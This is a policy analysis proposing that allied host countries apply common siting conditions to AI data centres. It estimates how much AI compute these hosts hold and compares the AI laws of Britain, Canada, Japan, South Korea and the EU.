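# Common conditions for AI data centres among allied host countries, and their place in international compute governance

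## What is proposed, and the background it needs

An AI data centre is a building or campus that houses thousands of specialised chips, with the power and cooling they need, to train AI models and run them for users. Most of the world's AI computing power is in the United States, but American companies also build and rent data centres abroad. Britain, Canada, Japan, South Korea and several European states host such sites or want to. These countries are middle powers, meaning they have economic and diplomatic weight but cannot match the United States or China in AI.

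A data centre's host state is the country where it stands, whoever owns or uses the site. A siting condition is a duty that a company accepts there in return for permission, power, land or support. The proposal is that allied host states should all apply the same minimum siting conditions, so that a company cannot seek out the weakest terms. Those conditions should then become one part of an international system for overseeing AI computing power. This is still only a proposal, but the pieces it would build on already exist.

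### Who owns what, and what the host supplies

A "foreign-run" data centre usually involves several layers of companies. At Sines, on the Portuguese coast, a firm called Start Campus builds and operates the campus. Nscale, a British company that rents out AI computing, installs Nvidia chips there. Microsoft takes the capacity, and *Start Campus in Sines to add 66,000 AI chips for Microsoft* (Laxmidas, 2026) reports that it uses this capacity to serve its own customers. Nscale (2026) gives late 2027 as the start date for the 66,000 chips, which add to about 12,600 from an earlier deal. Microsoft is a hyperscaler, one of the handful of companies, including Amazon and Google, that run very large data centres worldwide.

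The model runs on the cloud service. Its value lies in its weights, which the UK government's *Secure AI infrastructure* describes as the trained parameters that encode its capabilities. The developer that owns the weights may own none of the infrastructure the model runs on. For example, Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI hardware, reports that SoftBank or Oracle will own the chips at each of the seven US sites in Stargate, OpenAI's data-centre programme, and that all seven sites will be used for OpenAI's work. Because weights are files, a developer can move a model from one site to another without moving any chips.

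These layers determine which governments have a claim. *How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?* (Richardson, Yi and colleagues, 2025) sets out two conflicting principles of international law. The territorial principle gives a state jurisdiction over what happens on its soil, so Portugal has a claim at Sines. The nationality principle gives a state jurisdiction over its own companies wherever they act, so the United States has a claim on Microsoft at the same site, and the United Kingdom has one on Nscale. Neither claim guarantees control, which depends on enforcement power, the company's cooperation and existing agreements between the governments.

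A host that imposes conditions will very often be imposing them on a company that also answers to the US government. Richardson and colleagues catalogued 775 data centre projects in 123 countries outside the United States, up to the third quarter of 2024. US companies operated 18% of the projects, but those projects accounted for 48% of the total investment value, and for 56% of the value among projects with reported AI uses. The figures are rough. Investment stands in for computing capacity, which few projects disclose, and the researchers could not identify any operator for 36% of the total value. They also counted a company as an operator if it either ran the facility or provided the cloud service, so counting by building owner would give different figures.

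The host country mostly provides land, permits and a grid connection, and sometimes money. Norway's state export finance agency, Eksfin, was among the lenders that committed $790 million of debt to Nscale's site at Narvik, where Microsoft is again the customer (The Next Web, 2026). For data centres it regards as strategic, the British government now promises to reserve grid connections, speed up planning and allow on-site generation as a stopgap, according to *'Completely lacking in teeth'* (Alexander, 2026).

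Of these, the grid connection is probably worth the most, because it governs how soon the data centre can start earning revenue. *The Compute Coalition* (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, 2026) models the finances of a 100-megawatt AI data centre in ten countries. For an American site, a one-year delay cost about $550 million, or 5.5% of the project's value over its life, while doubling the price of electricity cost $441 million. The paper puts the typical time from project approval to running chips at 24 months in the United States, 34 in Britain and 42 in Germany. It describes its conclusions as tentative, since much of the relevant data is proprietary, and treats the ranking of countries as more reliable than any single figure. But the ranking is enough to explain why companies compare hosts so closely, and why a government that can shorten the wait has bargaining power.

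### Compute, and why governments can see it

Compute is the processing capacity of AI chips. Engineers and officials measure it in chips, megawatts or operations per second, and these units convert only roughly into one another. Epoch AI puts the Stargate site at Abilene, Texas, at 0.6 gigawatts and half a million "H100-equivalents" (the H100 is an older Nvidia chip used as a reference unit), or 1.2 kilowatts each. For a planned site at Loughton, north-east of London, Nscale gave figures of 50 megawatts and 23,040 newer chips, or about 2.2 kilowatts per chip. The newer chip draws more power and does much more computation, so neither a chip count nor a power figure is much use without the chip's model.

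A FLOP is one arithmetic operation on decimal numbers. The term does two jobs, which causes confusion: FLOP per second measures how fast a cluster works, while a total in FLOP measures how much work went into a model. Suppose 10,000 chips can each perform 10¹⁵ operations per second, and a developer keeps them 40% busy for 100 days, which is 8.64 million seconds. The total is

10,000 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 × 8,640,000 ≈ 3.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

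A regulator who knows only the chips and the dates can replace the 40% with 100% and get an upper limit, here about 8.6 × 10²⁵, without seeing any code or data. This limit applies to one site, so a developer who spreads a run over clusters in three countries can exceed what any one host would calculate. This is a large part of the case for hosts sharing information.

In training, the developer feeds enormous amounts of data through the model and adjusts it over weeks or months to produce the weights. Inference is the use of the finished model to answer queries. Brookings' *The national security implications of building frontier AI data centers overseas* (2026) explains that inference works better close to users, because distance adds delay, whereas training is far less tied to any location. A host with many users nearby therefore has some natural advantage in keeping inference, but rather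 little in keeping training. It is uncertain which of them will fill the hosts' data centres. The International Energy Agency thinks AI's energy use has shifted decisively towards inference, Brookings notes, while the Electric Power Research Institute and Epoch AI found the trend unclear.

At the leading edge, both need frontier compute, meaning chip clusters large enough to train or widely serve the most capable models. Clusters of that size are hard to hide, and Brookings calls data centres "costly to conceal". A cluster that draws hundreds of megawatts needs a substation, a cooling plant and planning permission, and Epoch AI publishes satellite images of the Stargate sites alongside its estimates of their capacity. By contrast, anyone with access to model weights or a dataset can copy them in hours without changing anything outside the machine. This difference is the physical basis of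 compute governance, in which governments use chips and data centres to observe or regulate AI development.

This has two weaknesses. First, Brookings points out that individual chips such as Nvidia's H100 and H200 are portable enough to smuggle. Second, a picture of a building's roof gives an idea of how much computing the building can do, but not of what it is doing or for whom. The operator has that information. Richardson and colleagues, drawing on earlier work by Lennart Heim and others, suggest that operators could keep records, check AI companies' commitments about their use of compute, and enforce rules. A siting condition is one way for a host to require this.

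### Stargate UK

A host may not dare to ask for conditions, and Britain's experience in 2026 shows the difficulty. On 16 September 2025 OpenAI announced a British branch of Stargate. Nscale would host Nvidia chips at several sites, including Cobalt Park, which is in a newly designated "AI Growth Zone" in north-east England. In *Introducing Stargate UK* (2025), OpenAI said only that it would "explore offtake" of up to 8,000 chips in early 2026, with the potential to reach 31,000 over time. Computer Weekly's *OpenAI ‘pauses’ Stargate UK* noted that the plan rested on a memorandum of understanding with the government.

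On 9 April 2026 OpenAI paused Stargate UK. It told reporters that it would go ahead "when the right conditions such as regulation and the cost of energy" allowed long-term investment, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Pauses Stargate UK Data Center Citing Energy Costs* (2026). The Next Web's *OpenAI pauses Stargate UK* (2026) reports that the regulation was mainly copyright law as it applies to AI. OpenAI had therefore told the UK government which of its policies stood in the way, without cancelling the project.

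It is hard to say how much of this was bargaining. Bloomberg linked the pause to OpenAI's effort to rein in spending before a stock market listing. In July the Guardian reported that OpenAI had apparently never visited a key site before the announcement. Stan (2026), in *OpenAI never visited its Stargate UK site, Guardian finds*, took this as a sign of poor due diligence behind the whole programme. By October an AFP report described OpenAI as having withdrawn. Perhaps the plan was never substantial and British policy was a convenient excuse. There is no public evidence that OpenAI took the planned chips to another country instead. But if ministers in a host country cannot tell whether a company is making a threat or an excuse, they feel the same pressure to give way.

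The same AFP report, published as BNN Bloomberg's *Microsoft pulled out of AI data centre deal with a U.K. startup* (2026), covered a second loss. Microsoft had dropped its plan to lease capacity from Nscale at Loughton after grid officials reportedly told Nscale that the site would have no power until the 2030s. Five months earlier, the same two companies had enlarged their project at Sines in Portugal, where Start Campus already holds permits for 1.2 gigawatts. No source connects the two deals, and Microsoft said its decision concerned a single site, so this is not evidence that Portugal took chips from Britain. Common conditions would not have saved the Loughton deal either, because the site lacked electricity. But the episode does show how easily companies with sites in several countries can put their next chips wherever the terms and timing suit them.

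As a result, each host has a reason not to set conditions alone. Two countries might offer equal power at equal prices, and both might want operators to keep records of large training runs. If only one requires the records, a company has a reason to choose the other, even if the burden is slight. Each government can foresee this, so each waits, and neither gets the records. If both require them, the company can't avoid the requirement by choosing one country over the other, though it can still go to a third.

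### The proposal in two parts

The first part of the proposal is a host coalition, a group of states that apply the same minimum siting conditions to large AI data centres. Members could require more than the minimum but not less. Each country can still decide its own conditions on water, noise and local jobs. The conditions that bear on AI governance concern who operates the chips, who the largest customers are, how big the training runs get and how well the site protects the model weights.

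The second part would make those conditions a component of international compute governance. If operators in Britain, Canada and Japan have to keep the same records in the same form, the three governments can add them up, check them against one another and eventually supply them to a wider regime, if states agree on one. This part depends on the first, but the first could go ahead alone. Hosts could agree on common terms only to improve their bargaining position with the hyperscalers, without sharing any records, and some governments would surely prefer to stop there.

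No group of states had announced common conditions of this kind by early December 2026. Existing conditions are national or municipal, and others have only been proposed. Britain went furthest on its own, though its conditions bind nobody outside the country. HM Treasury's *The Data Centre Covenant* (2026), published on 28 October, lists tests that "strategic" data centres must pass to qualify for extra government help. They cover energy costs, local investment, environmental standards, jobs and security. The security test includes sharing "relevant information" with government, according to a summary by the news site Bot Mutiny, *UK Data Centre Covenant Sets Five Tests for Data Centres* (2026). Bot Mutiny also found no penalty for failing a test and no definition yet of "strategic". It is unclear whether "relevant information" could cover training runs. Kat Jones, a Scottish campaigner whom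 Alexander interviewed, called the Covenant "completely lacking in teeth". That may be too harsh a judgment of its design, since a company that fails the tests forgoes a faster grid connection, and Phillips-Robins and colleagues estimate that a year's delay can cost hundreds of millions of dollars.

The closest precedent for joint conditions is a pact that forty mayors on four continents signed in June 2026 through C40, a climate alliance of nearly 100 cities. It sets the terms on which they would accept AI data centres, covering clean energy, water, choice of site and benefits to residents, but not what the chips compute. The mayor of Phoenix, Kate Gallego, gave a reason that a host coalition would also give, which is that without a united front, developers will look for cities too weak to demand anything better. Hajdari (2026), in *40 mayors worldwide unite to fight back*, also reported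 that no city signed in Southeast Asia, where Malaysia in particular has been drawing investment from Microsoft, Google and Nvidia.

The European Union is a partial exception, because its member states can legislate together. The law firm BCLP describes EU plans for new laws on chips and cloud computing, but these aim to reduce reliance on suppliers from outside the bloc, not to set terms for foreign companies that come to build. Elsewhere the idea is still at the advocacy stage. Phillips-Robins and colleagues recommend common transparency and incident-reporting standards among democracies. However, they count the United States as a partner and want it to outbuild authoritarian rivals, whereas a host coalition would mostly be negotiating with American firms. Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026) makes the more general case that middle powers can together preserve a freedom of action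 that none could secure alone. In October, Chatham House's *Can the UK drive middle power coordination on AI?* (2026) was still urging Britain to help advance such cooperation.

A coalition that wanted to go further would first have to measure how much AI compute its members hold, since that limits what they can ask. It would need to draft a minimum text that governments with different laws and ambitions could all accept. It would then have to estimate leakage, the compute that would move to countries outside the group because of the conditions, and give each member a reason to join and to stay when a company offers it a private deal. It would need a body to set and revise the conditions, which could be new or an existing one such as the International Network of government AI testing institutes or the US-led supply-chain partnership Pax Silica. The text would have to be compatible with the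 export licences that the US Commerce Department requires for advanced chips, and be defensible under trade agreements. Members would also need to accept one another's inspections, so that companies did not face a separate audit by each country. Only then could they pool what operators report into a register of large training runs, and connect that register to any wider treaty or regime that other states might agree on.

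## Measuring how much AI compute the allied hosts hold

Before the members of a host coalition could decide what to ask for, they would need to know how much of the world's AI compute they had to bargain with. No published figure covers exactly this group of countries, so they would have to estimate it from data that researchers collected for other purposes. The result would depend heavily on whether they counted compute by location, owner or user.

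### Location, owner and user

The chips at the Sines campus count towards a different country's total depending on whether they are counted by location, owner or user. They count towards Portugal's total by location and Britain's by owner, assuming that Nscale keeps title to the chips it installs. They count towards the American total by user because Microsoft takes the capacity, although Microsoft's own customers could be anywhere.

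Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. It tracks purchases of chips made by Nvidia, Google, AMD, Huawei and Amazon, using company disclosures and analysts' estimates. The count ignores where chips are located, so it treats a Microsoft chip in Norway the same as one in Iowa.

Use is the hardest of the three to measure. Epoch AI warns that its ownership data do not track who uses the chips, and that most frontier developers do not own the chips they train on. It thinks others outside the frontier labs probably use most AI compute, though the top labs may use a much larger share within a few years. These findings do not break down use by country.

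Throughout the AI industry, what a country's companies hold differs from what is located on its territory. Liu and Turobov (2026), in *AI supply chain country report*, divide the supply chain into 137 elements and record which countries hold a position in each. Companies headquartered in Switzerland hold nine positions, while activity on Swiss soil accounts for one. Vietnam has one position through its companies and four through activity on its soil.

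A host coalition should start by counting compute by location, because governments can set siting conditions only through their power over their own territory. But ownership determines whom the members will negotiate with, and another government may include the same data centres in its own count. The Washington think tank CNAS (2025) argues that the country that leads in deploying compute worldwide, by which it means the United States, will have critical leverage over the rules for how compute is used.

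### Where the chips are

The usual source for location is Epoch AI's database of more than 500 GPU clusters (GPUs are the chips that do most AI work). In May 2025, Epoch AI found, the United States had about three-quarters of the total performance of these clusters and China 15%, while Germany, Japan and France were marginal. Phillips-Robins and colleagues give 14% for China and less than 5% for the European Union. The share left for every country other than the United States and China is therefore

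100 − 75 − 14 = 11%.

The 11% of compute held outside the United States and China includes the EU, but also the Gulf states, India, Malaysia and every other country, so the coalition's share must be lower. Handling the same data differently changes the figure only slightly. Visuals for Humans' *Compute Power by Geography*, which uses only the 482 clusters with known locations and performance, puts the United States at 77.6% and China at 10.8%, leaving 11.6%. Gaps in the database are a bigger worry. Staff at the Federal Reserve (2026) treat its Chinese figures as a lower bound, and if China has more compute than the data show, the share held outside the two countries is below 11%.

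In October 2026 Epoch AI published a second estimate, built from customs records. Its *Geopolitics of AI* reports that 72% of the AI compute acquired since 2022 ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, including chips that China makes itself. The other 18% went to all other countries. *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距* (何, 2026), a Taiwanese news report on the release, explains that the method works because companies in Taiwan package nearly all advanced AI chips. Trade records can therefore capture small installations that nobody announces, which may be why the share for other countries is larger than in the first estimate.

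However, a chip can move to another country after it is imported. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024–25, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. Epoch AI considers this gap consistent with smuggling. Its median estimate is that smugglers had brought 660,000 H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, about a third of China's total. If the import data count any of those chips in the country they passed through, the 18% figure is too high.

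Epoch AI also measures individual sites from satellite images and permits. Its database now covers 99 large AI data centres with a combined 15.7 gigawatts of computing equipment. The five largest are all American and account for 4.4 gigawatts, or 28%. The database is the best evidence on any single site but poor evidence on national shares. Epoch AI estimates that it covers 46% of the world's AI compute, with a 90% range of 30% to 79%, and says that it still consists mostly of American sites. A Japanese campus may be missing from the database only because nobody has examined it yet.

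Some estimates of the American share are much lower. Richardson and colleagues cite an estimate by Synergy Research Group, a market research firm, that the United States has 54% of worldwide compute capacity. That estimate covers all hyperscaler data centres, which run email, storage and ordinary web services as well as AI. Counting buildings gives an even lower share. The United States has 5,427 data centres, more than ten times as many as any other country, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), and Insurance Business' *US AI imports surge, report finds* puts that at 45% of the world total. Other countries, including China, hold about a quarter of the world's AI chips, so the building count, which puts their share at more than half, is a poor guide to AI compute.

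In their own review, Richardson and colleagues looked instead at who runs the data centres outside the United States. They ran the same query for 193 countries in Perplexity, an AI search tool, and checked the results by hand. Because they asked about "sovereign compute projects", the search probably turned up more government-backed schemes than a neutral one would have. It also predates most of today's large AI campuses. With those caveats, the results suggest that hosts seldom run their own AI infrastructure. Measured by value, domestic companies operated 19% of AI projects and American companies operated 56%. The researchers could not identify an operator for the remaining 25%.

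### Narrowing the remainder to the coalition

A rough calculation shows how much of this remainder the allied hosts might hold. Suppose the EU holds 4% of the world's AI compute, and Britain, Canada, Japan, South Korea and Norway together hold half of the remaining 7%. A coalition of all of them would then hold 7.5%. If the same proportions apply to the 18% in the customs data, the coalition would hold about 12%. The EU figure has some basis, but the half share for the other five countries is only an assumption. A coalition could replace it with the estimates of national shares in Epoch AI's open database of chip imports, which are based on customs records and were last updated in November 2026.

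Most of the other evidence suggests that even 7.5% is too high. Phillips-Robins and colleagues found no major publicly known concentrations of AI chips operating in South Korea, Italy or Australia. They also estimate that all of Europe's major reported AI data centres together have less computing power than one Amazon campus for Anthropic in New Carlisle, Indiana. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025), the paper behind the cluster database, describes Britain, Germany and Japan as marginal, though it adds that a system's location does not necessarily determine who uses it. The 7.5% estimate also assumes that every EU member joins.

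Rankings of data centres of all kinds are a poor measure of the coalition's bargaining power because they include facilities such as banks' server halls, which give governments no leverage over AI developers. Britain and Japan look stronger in these rankings than in measures of AI compute. Computer Weekly placed Britain fourth in the world with about 1.76 gigawatts, behind the United States, China and Japan.

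### Capacity under construction

A government negotiates mainly over sites that do not exist yet, so its share of new capacity matters more than its share of existing capacity. New capacity will also soon far exceed what is running now. According to Josh You's *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months*, the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown by a factor of about 2.5 a year since 2024. If the world's total grew at that rate for two years, it would be 6.25 times as large, and 84% of it would be capacity not yet installed today.

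何 reports that 78% of newly acquired AI compute went to the United States in the first half of 2026, which is the best recent indication of where compute is going. No matching figure exists for China, but if its share stayed at about 10%, the rest of the world got about 12%. Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast* projects that in 2031 Europe will have about 5% of the world's AI compute, China 15%, and all other countries outside the United States 11%.

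| What is counted | United States | China | Everyone else |
|---|---|---|---|
| Performance of known clusters, May 2025 | 75% | 14% | 11% |
| AI compute acquired since 2022 | 72% | 10% | 18% |
| AI compute acquired in the first half of 2026 | 78% | 10% (assumed) | 12% |
| Forecast for 2031 | 69% | 15% | 16% |

The rows use different methods, so the rise to 16% in the last one does not show a recovery. The second and third rows, which come from the same source, suggest that other countries' share has been shrinking. In IANS's *US to hold 80 pc of global computing power* (2026), US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent expects this to continue, with the American share reaching 80% by 2028. He starts from about 60% in 2025, well below Epoch AI's figure, so he may be counting something broader than AI chips. He was also promoting the administration's policies.

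Within the remainder, the allied hosts seem to be losing ground to other countries. Computer Weekly expects Britain to fall from fourth to seventh once planned sites are counted, as India, Malaysia and Australia overtake it. Of those three, only Australia is an obvious candidate for the coalition. Europe 2031 also finds a shortfall for Europe as a whole, projecting 21 gigawatts there by 2031, when a handful of very large projects outside Europe and the United States already add up to almost 24.

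Announced plans should be heavily discounted, however. Computer Weekly reports that London has 1.53 gigawatts in operation, 1.82 including sites under construction, and 3.25 including the whole pipeline. About 0.3 gigawatts is therefore under construction, while nearly five times as much is only proposed. Arnold, in *AI Data Center Build Advances at Full Speed*, counts more than 23 gigawatts under construction worldwide. London's share would be a little over 1%, although the two surveys may define capacity differently.

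Mixing finished and unfinished sites can also distort estimates of a group's share of world compute. Liang (2026), in *US dominates world's largest AI data centers*, reports that some 60 sites, operating or under construction, have a combined capacity equivalent to about 12 million H100s, or 27% of the compute deployed worldwide. This implies a world total of about 44 million, compared with 17.1 million in Stanford HAI's report. Rapid growth explains part of the difference, but part of it probably comes from dividing planned capacity by deployed capacity. A coalition calculating its own share should count planned and deployed capacity separately.

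### The comparison with oil exporters

Phillips-Robins and colleagues are more optimistic about what a small share can do. They argue that a country or bloc with a meaningful share of AI infrastructure could gain a position similar to that of OPEC, the organisation of oil-exporting states. They say even a share below 10% would probably be enough to do real harm if the bloc could credibly threaten to take it offline.

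In the short run this is plausible, because a site that already has electricity is hard to replace. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, has said that his company's biggest problem is finding power. Phillips-Robins and colleagues estimate that a new 100-megawatt AI data centre earns nearly $200 million a month at full capacity. At that rate, if a coalition shut down one gigawatt of data centres, the companies involved would lose about $2 billion a month, and some of their customers would be unable to find computing capacity elsewhere.

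But the shock would not last. If the world's AI compute grows by a factor *g* each year and a bloc withdraws a share *s*, the time needed to get back to the old total is

*t* = ln(1 / (1 − *s*)) / ln(*g*).

With *s* at 7.5% and *g* at 2.5, *t* is 0.085 years, or 31 days. Emberson's *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months* gives a rate of 3.3 for the total since 2022, which shortens *t* to 24 days. The chips that fill the gap would have had other uses, so the loss is real, but it amounts to setting the whole industry back by about a month. The loss would also be uneven, since a hyperscaler with most of its chips in America would survive it, but a company such as Nscale, with much of its business in Europe, might not.

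Oil also differs from compute in who owns it and who gains when supply is cut. OPEC's members have historically pumped around a third of the world's crude, and their governments mostly own it. When they cut production, the price rises and they earn more on each barrel they still sell. A host government doesn't own the chips on its territory. If it closes a site, it loses tax revenue and jobs, and any rise in the price of compute benefits companies with chips elsewhere.

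Oil can also be extracted only where there are deposits, whereas companies can install chips almost anywhere with power. Lokshin (2026), in *Cheap Energy Might Not Be Enough*, a World Bank working paper, modelled 85 countries and found that the cost of producing compute differs by only 12–20% between them, because most of the cost is hardware, which sells at a world price. He argues that credible institutions are what is scarce, including stable regulation, enforceable data rules and political alignment with the buyers. This helps the allied hosts, which have such institutions when many cheaper locations do not. But a government that switched off a lawfully built data centre to win a dispute would destroy the credibility that led companies to choose that country.

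The likely use of the sites weakens the threat further. Phillips-Robins and colleagues describe 100 megawatts as large but no longer big enough for frontier training, and few allied sites are much bigger. The sites probably do mostly inference, much of it for people nearby, because some customers need fast responses and some data laws require local processing. There are no public data on what each site runs, so this is a deduction from size and location. If it is right, closing such a site in Japan would hurt Japanese banks and hospitals first, and the developer would still be able to train its next model in Texas.

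A threat to withdraw capacity would therefore be credible only under fairly demanding conditions. The members would need a legal power to suspend sites, and that power would have to survive a court challenge. They would also have to use it together. Local services would need somewhere else to run, and the sites would have to do work that matters abroad, as a very large Nordic or Portuguese campus might. In *Datacenter Delusions*, Leicht asks whether any country can become an "AI oil state" and finds that many governments now buying compute are not on track to get strategic leverage from it.

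Refusing or slowing the next permit is a more believable threat. It breaks no contract and interrupts no service, and the host risks only investment it does not yet have. It works best on companies that have already invested in the country, which Phillips-Robins and colleagues say are easier to regulate and negotiate with than those serving it from abroad. They estimate that a three-month delay costs about $178 million for a 100-megawatt American site. The coalition has perhaps a tenth of the world's new capacity at most, so it could not stop a hyperscaler from growing. It could slow growth in its members' markets, however, which would give a company good reason to accept conditions that cost less than the delay.

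## Finding terms the hosts could all accept

Before hosts can withhold permits from companies that refuse their conditions, they have to agree on what to ask for. Their laws and their reasons for wanting data centres differ a good deal, and many hosts compete for the same projects.

### Comparing the hosts' AI laws

*Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) provides the best like-for-like comparison. It covers the European Union and nineteen other jurisdictions, chosen because they have some influence over AI but no frontier developer. Between 8 June and 30 July 2026, five researchers searched gazettes, statute databases and ministry websites for texts on general-purpose AI, meaning models that can do many kinds of task. They accepted only original documents, not summaries or press reports.

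They extracted every provision from each text in four areas: assessing large-scale risks, testing models and checking claims about them, prohibiting certain uses or capabilities, and reporting serious incidents. They recorded who had the duty and whether it was binding. They also recorded when a full search found nothing in an area, so a blank means they searched and found no provision. Outside experts then checked the findings for each jurisdiction. The 101 texts contained 382 provisions, but only 85 of the provisions (22%) were binding.

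| Host | Binding provisions | Binding duty on model developers | Reporting of serious AI incidents |
|---|---|---|---|
| European Union | 26 | Yes, with a threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP | Binding on developers |
| Britain | 12 | No | Non-binding template |
| South Korea | 8 | Yes, with a threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP | Voluntary, financial firms only |
| Canada | A few | No | None |
| Japan | None | No | Guidance for public bodies and their suppliers |
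| France and Germany (own law) | None | No | None |

The counts measure how much a government has written, which is a poor guide to how much it demands. All twelve of Britain's binding provisions are in two statutes on online safety and crime, and none applies to developers of general-purpose models. The categories also come partly from the EU's AI Act, so the EU was bound to score well. An AI model helped extract about 80% of the records. A researcher checked each one, but nobody on the team had a good working knowledge of Korean or German.

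The researchers contradict themselves on South Korea. They write in the abstract that no jurisdiction outside the EU legally requires developers to evaluate their models, but in the findings they list Article 30 of South Korea's Framework Act as such a requirement. They also leave out defence, data-centre policy and the Nordic states.

Two non-binding statements from the autumn of 2026 give a rough idea of what governments would like. Canada, Germany, Norway, Denmark, Finland, Iceland and the European Commission signed *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026), which calls for mandatory testing before release and shared reporting of serious incidents. Britain, France, Japan, South Korea and Sweden were not on the September list of signatories, which remained open.

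In November France issued its own statement, the Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026), which promises a common framework for evaluating frontier models and treats incident reporting and verification as urgent. The Prime Minister of Canada published the same text under the title *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026), and *Finland's AI Safety Push* (Teige, 2026) reports that Finland also joined.

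### Britain

Britain has one of the world's leading institutes for testing AI models but no law requiring developers to submit their models. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026), a report by MPs, identifies ten gaps in the country's rules, including the lack of statutory access to models, of mandatory incident reporting and of any power to halt a release.

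In October the Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026) said that the British government would consider how companies should report serious AI incidents and near misses, using a cyber security bill already before parliament. The government then proposed a new clause for that bill. *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms* (Smith, 2026) reports that the clause would give ministers very broad discretion to inspect AI companies anywhere in the world and test their systems.

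On 6 December the business secretary, Jonathan Reynolds, rejected calls to make independent testing compulsory. Business Quarter's *Government resists mandatory frontier AI testing* (2026) reports his warning that Britain could lose access to technology developed overseas if it legislated alone. In the same interview, he said an AI law was "not something any one country could pass". Constantin also covered the interview in *Reynolds says UK AI law is ‘not something any one country could pass’* (2026).

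The British government would rather use its 2027 G20 presidency to get an international agreement first, Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026) reported. Its proposed Manchester Compact would call for human intervention, incident reporting and independent safety checks, according to EconoTimes' *UK PM Burnham Puts Human Control of AI at Center* (2026).

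Reynolds objects to Britain acting alone, so his argument partly supports a host coalition. His fear of losing access is harder to answer, because a coalition without the United States would still depend on American models. However, holding back from regulation does not guarantee access either. Brookings recounts that in June 2026 a US export-control directive led Anthropic to suspend two models for all users until the US government lifted the controls. Siting conditions also threaten access less than a testing law would, because a company that disliked them could still serve British customers from abroad.

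Britain depends on the United States for chips, cloud services and the missiles that carry its nuclear warheads. It seems to want to host data centres mainly to attract investment, judging by the lenient terms of the Data Centre Covenant. It also cares about safety oversight, but so far has pursued it through voluntary testing and diplomacy.

### Canada

Canada signed both of the autumn's statements but has no domestic requirement to report serious AI incidents. A Canadian expert told Schwab and colleagues that a general AI law was unlikely because the government's priority is commercialisation. The expert also said that Canada's voluntary code has little influence because the major frontier developers have not signed it. The government's 2026 strategy would expand its AI safety institute, which can measure models but has no power to act on the results.

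Canada most wants computing capacity under its own control. RUSI's *Middle Powers Must Win the AI Deployment Race* puts Canada's Sovereign AI Compute Strategy at £1.1 billion and its planned defence spending at nearly £43.4 billion over five years. Canada is the first country outside the EU to join the bloc's £150 billion defence-purchasing programme. Membership gives it more choice of suppliers, but it still shares air defence with the United States and buys most of its advanced chips from American companies. Canada would probably accept conditions that fitted its commercial plans and be wary of any that looked like the general AI law it has avoided.

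### Japan

Japan has no binding law that covers general-purpose models, but its government can demand more than this suggests. A Japanese expert told Schwab and colleagues that companies understand ministry guidance to mean "obey". Under a 2026 guideline, suppliers of generative AI to the government must complete check sheets on testing, and officials verify a system again after a major update. The government could therefore apply a siting condition quickly without legislation. The other members would have to decide whether guidance counts as meeting a common minimum.

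Its main national project is Noetra, which is developing models for robots and other machines. According to Brookings, 44 companies and organisations have invested in it. The planned cluster will use about 27,500 of Nvidia's Rubin chips. That is fewer than half the number Nscale is due to install for Microsoft at Sines, although the two sites may use different chip models.

Noetra is meant to give Japan more control over its industrial AI, but all of Noetra's chips remain exposed to US jurisdiction. Japan also relies on American forces for its defence. It appears to want secure data-centre capacity for its manufacturers considerably more than it wants safety oversight.

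### South Korea

South Korea is the only country in the twenty-jurisdiction study to have placed binding duties on developers by its own choice. The EU presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP carries systemic risk, though the developer can try to rebut this. Korea's threshold is 10²⁶ FLOP, and the model must also be state of the art and have potentially severe effects. A model trained with 3.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP would therefore fall within the EU's class but outside Korea's.

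Korea also pays domestic consortia to compete in building national models. Brookings reports that Epoch AI added four Korean models from the first half of 2026 to its list of notable models. The Korean science ministry counted 59 such models from the United States in all of 2025, 35 from China and eight from Korea. The project aims to build sovereign capacity, but it needs American processors. The dependence is partly mutual, because those processors need a type of memory chip that Korean companies lead in making.

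South Korea's relationship with the United States is much less equal in defence, since American troops help to deter North Korea. Few large AI sites are known to be operating in South Korea so far, so it could set conditions before most of them are built. It would have less reason to do so if it expected companies to build in Japan instead.

### The EU and its main hosts

The EU's law is the strongest in the group, but it applies to models and their developers, not to the data centres where the models run. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to enforce it against developers of general-purpose models. The Commission's AI Office can demand information, evaluate a model itself, order a developer to reduce risks and restrict or withdraw a model from the EU market. Fines can reach 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, The Next Web reported in August.

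These powers are wide but not yet easy to use. Schwab and colleagues note that no official technical standard exists for such models, that the detailed code of practice binds only the companies that sign it, and that earlier research found the AI Office short of resources. The law also leaves a gap that siting conditions could fill. If a company rented a Swedish site to train a model it never offered in Europe, the rules on placing models on the market would give the Commission little power over it. The site's operator would still be in Sweden and would already have to file energy data under the EU's 2023 Energy Efficiency Directive, which covers data centres with at least 500 kilowatts of computing equipment.

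The Commission opened a tender on 30 July 2026 for up to seven "gigafactories", which are very large AI computing sites. According to Brookings, public funding would be up to €10 billion, about half of it from Brussels, and private investors would provide at least €20 billion. That would be about €4.3 billion for each of seven sites, including €1.4 billion of public money. The sites are meant to reduce dependence on American cloud companies, whose data US authorities can reach even when it is stored abroad. *Away from the AI superpower arms race, towards trusted minilateral coalitions* (Liu, 2026) cites the US Cloud Act as an example.

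**France** prioritises sovereign capacity and initially opposed the EU's entry into Pax Silica. It has its own nuclear deterrent and model developer, Mistral, so it depends less on the United States than its neighbours do. But Mistral increasingly relies on Nvidia's chips and on Microsoft as a financier and customer. A condition that burdened foreign operators would also burden Mistral if it ran large sites.

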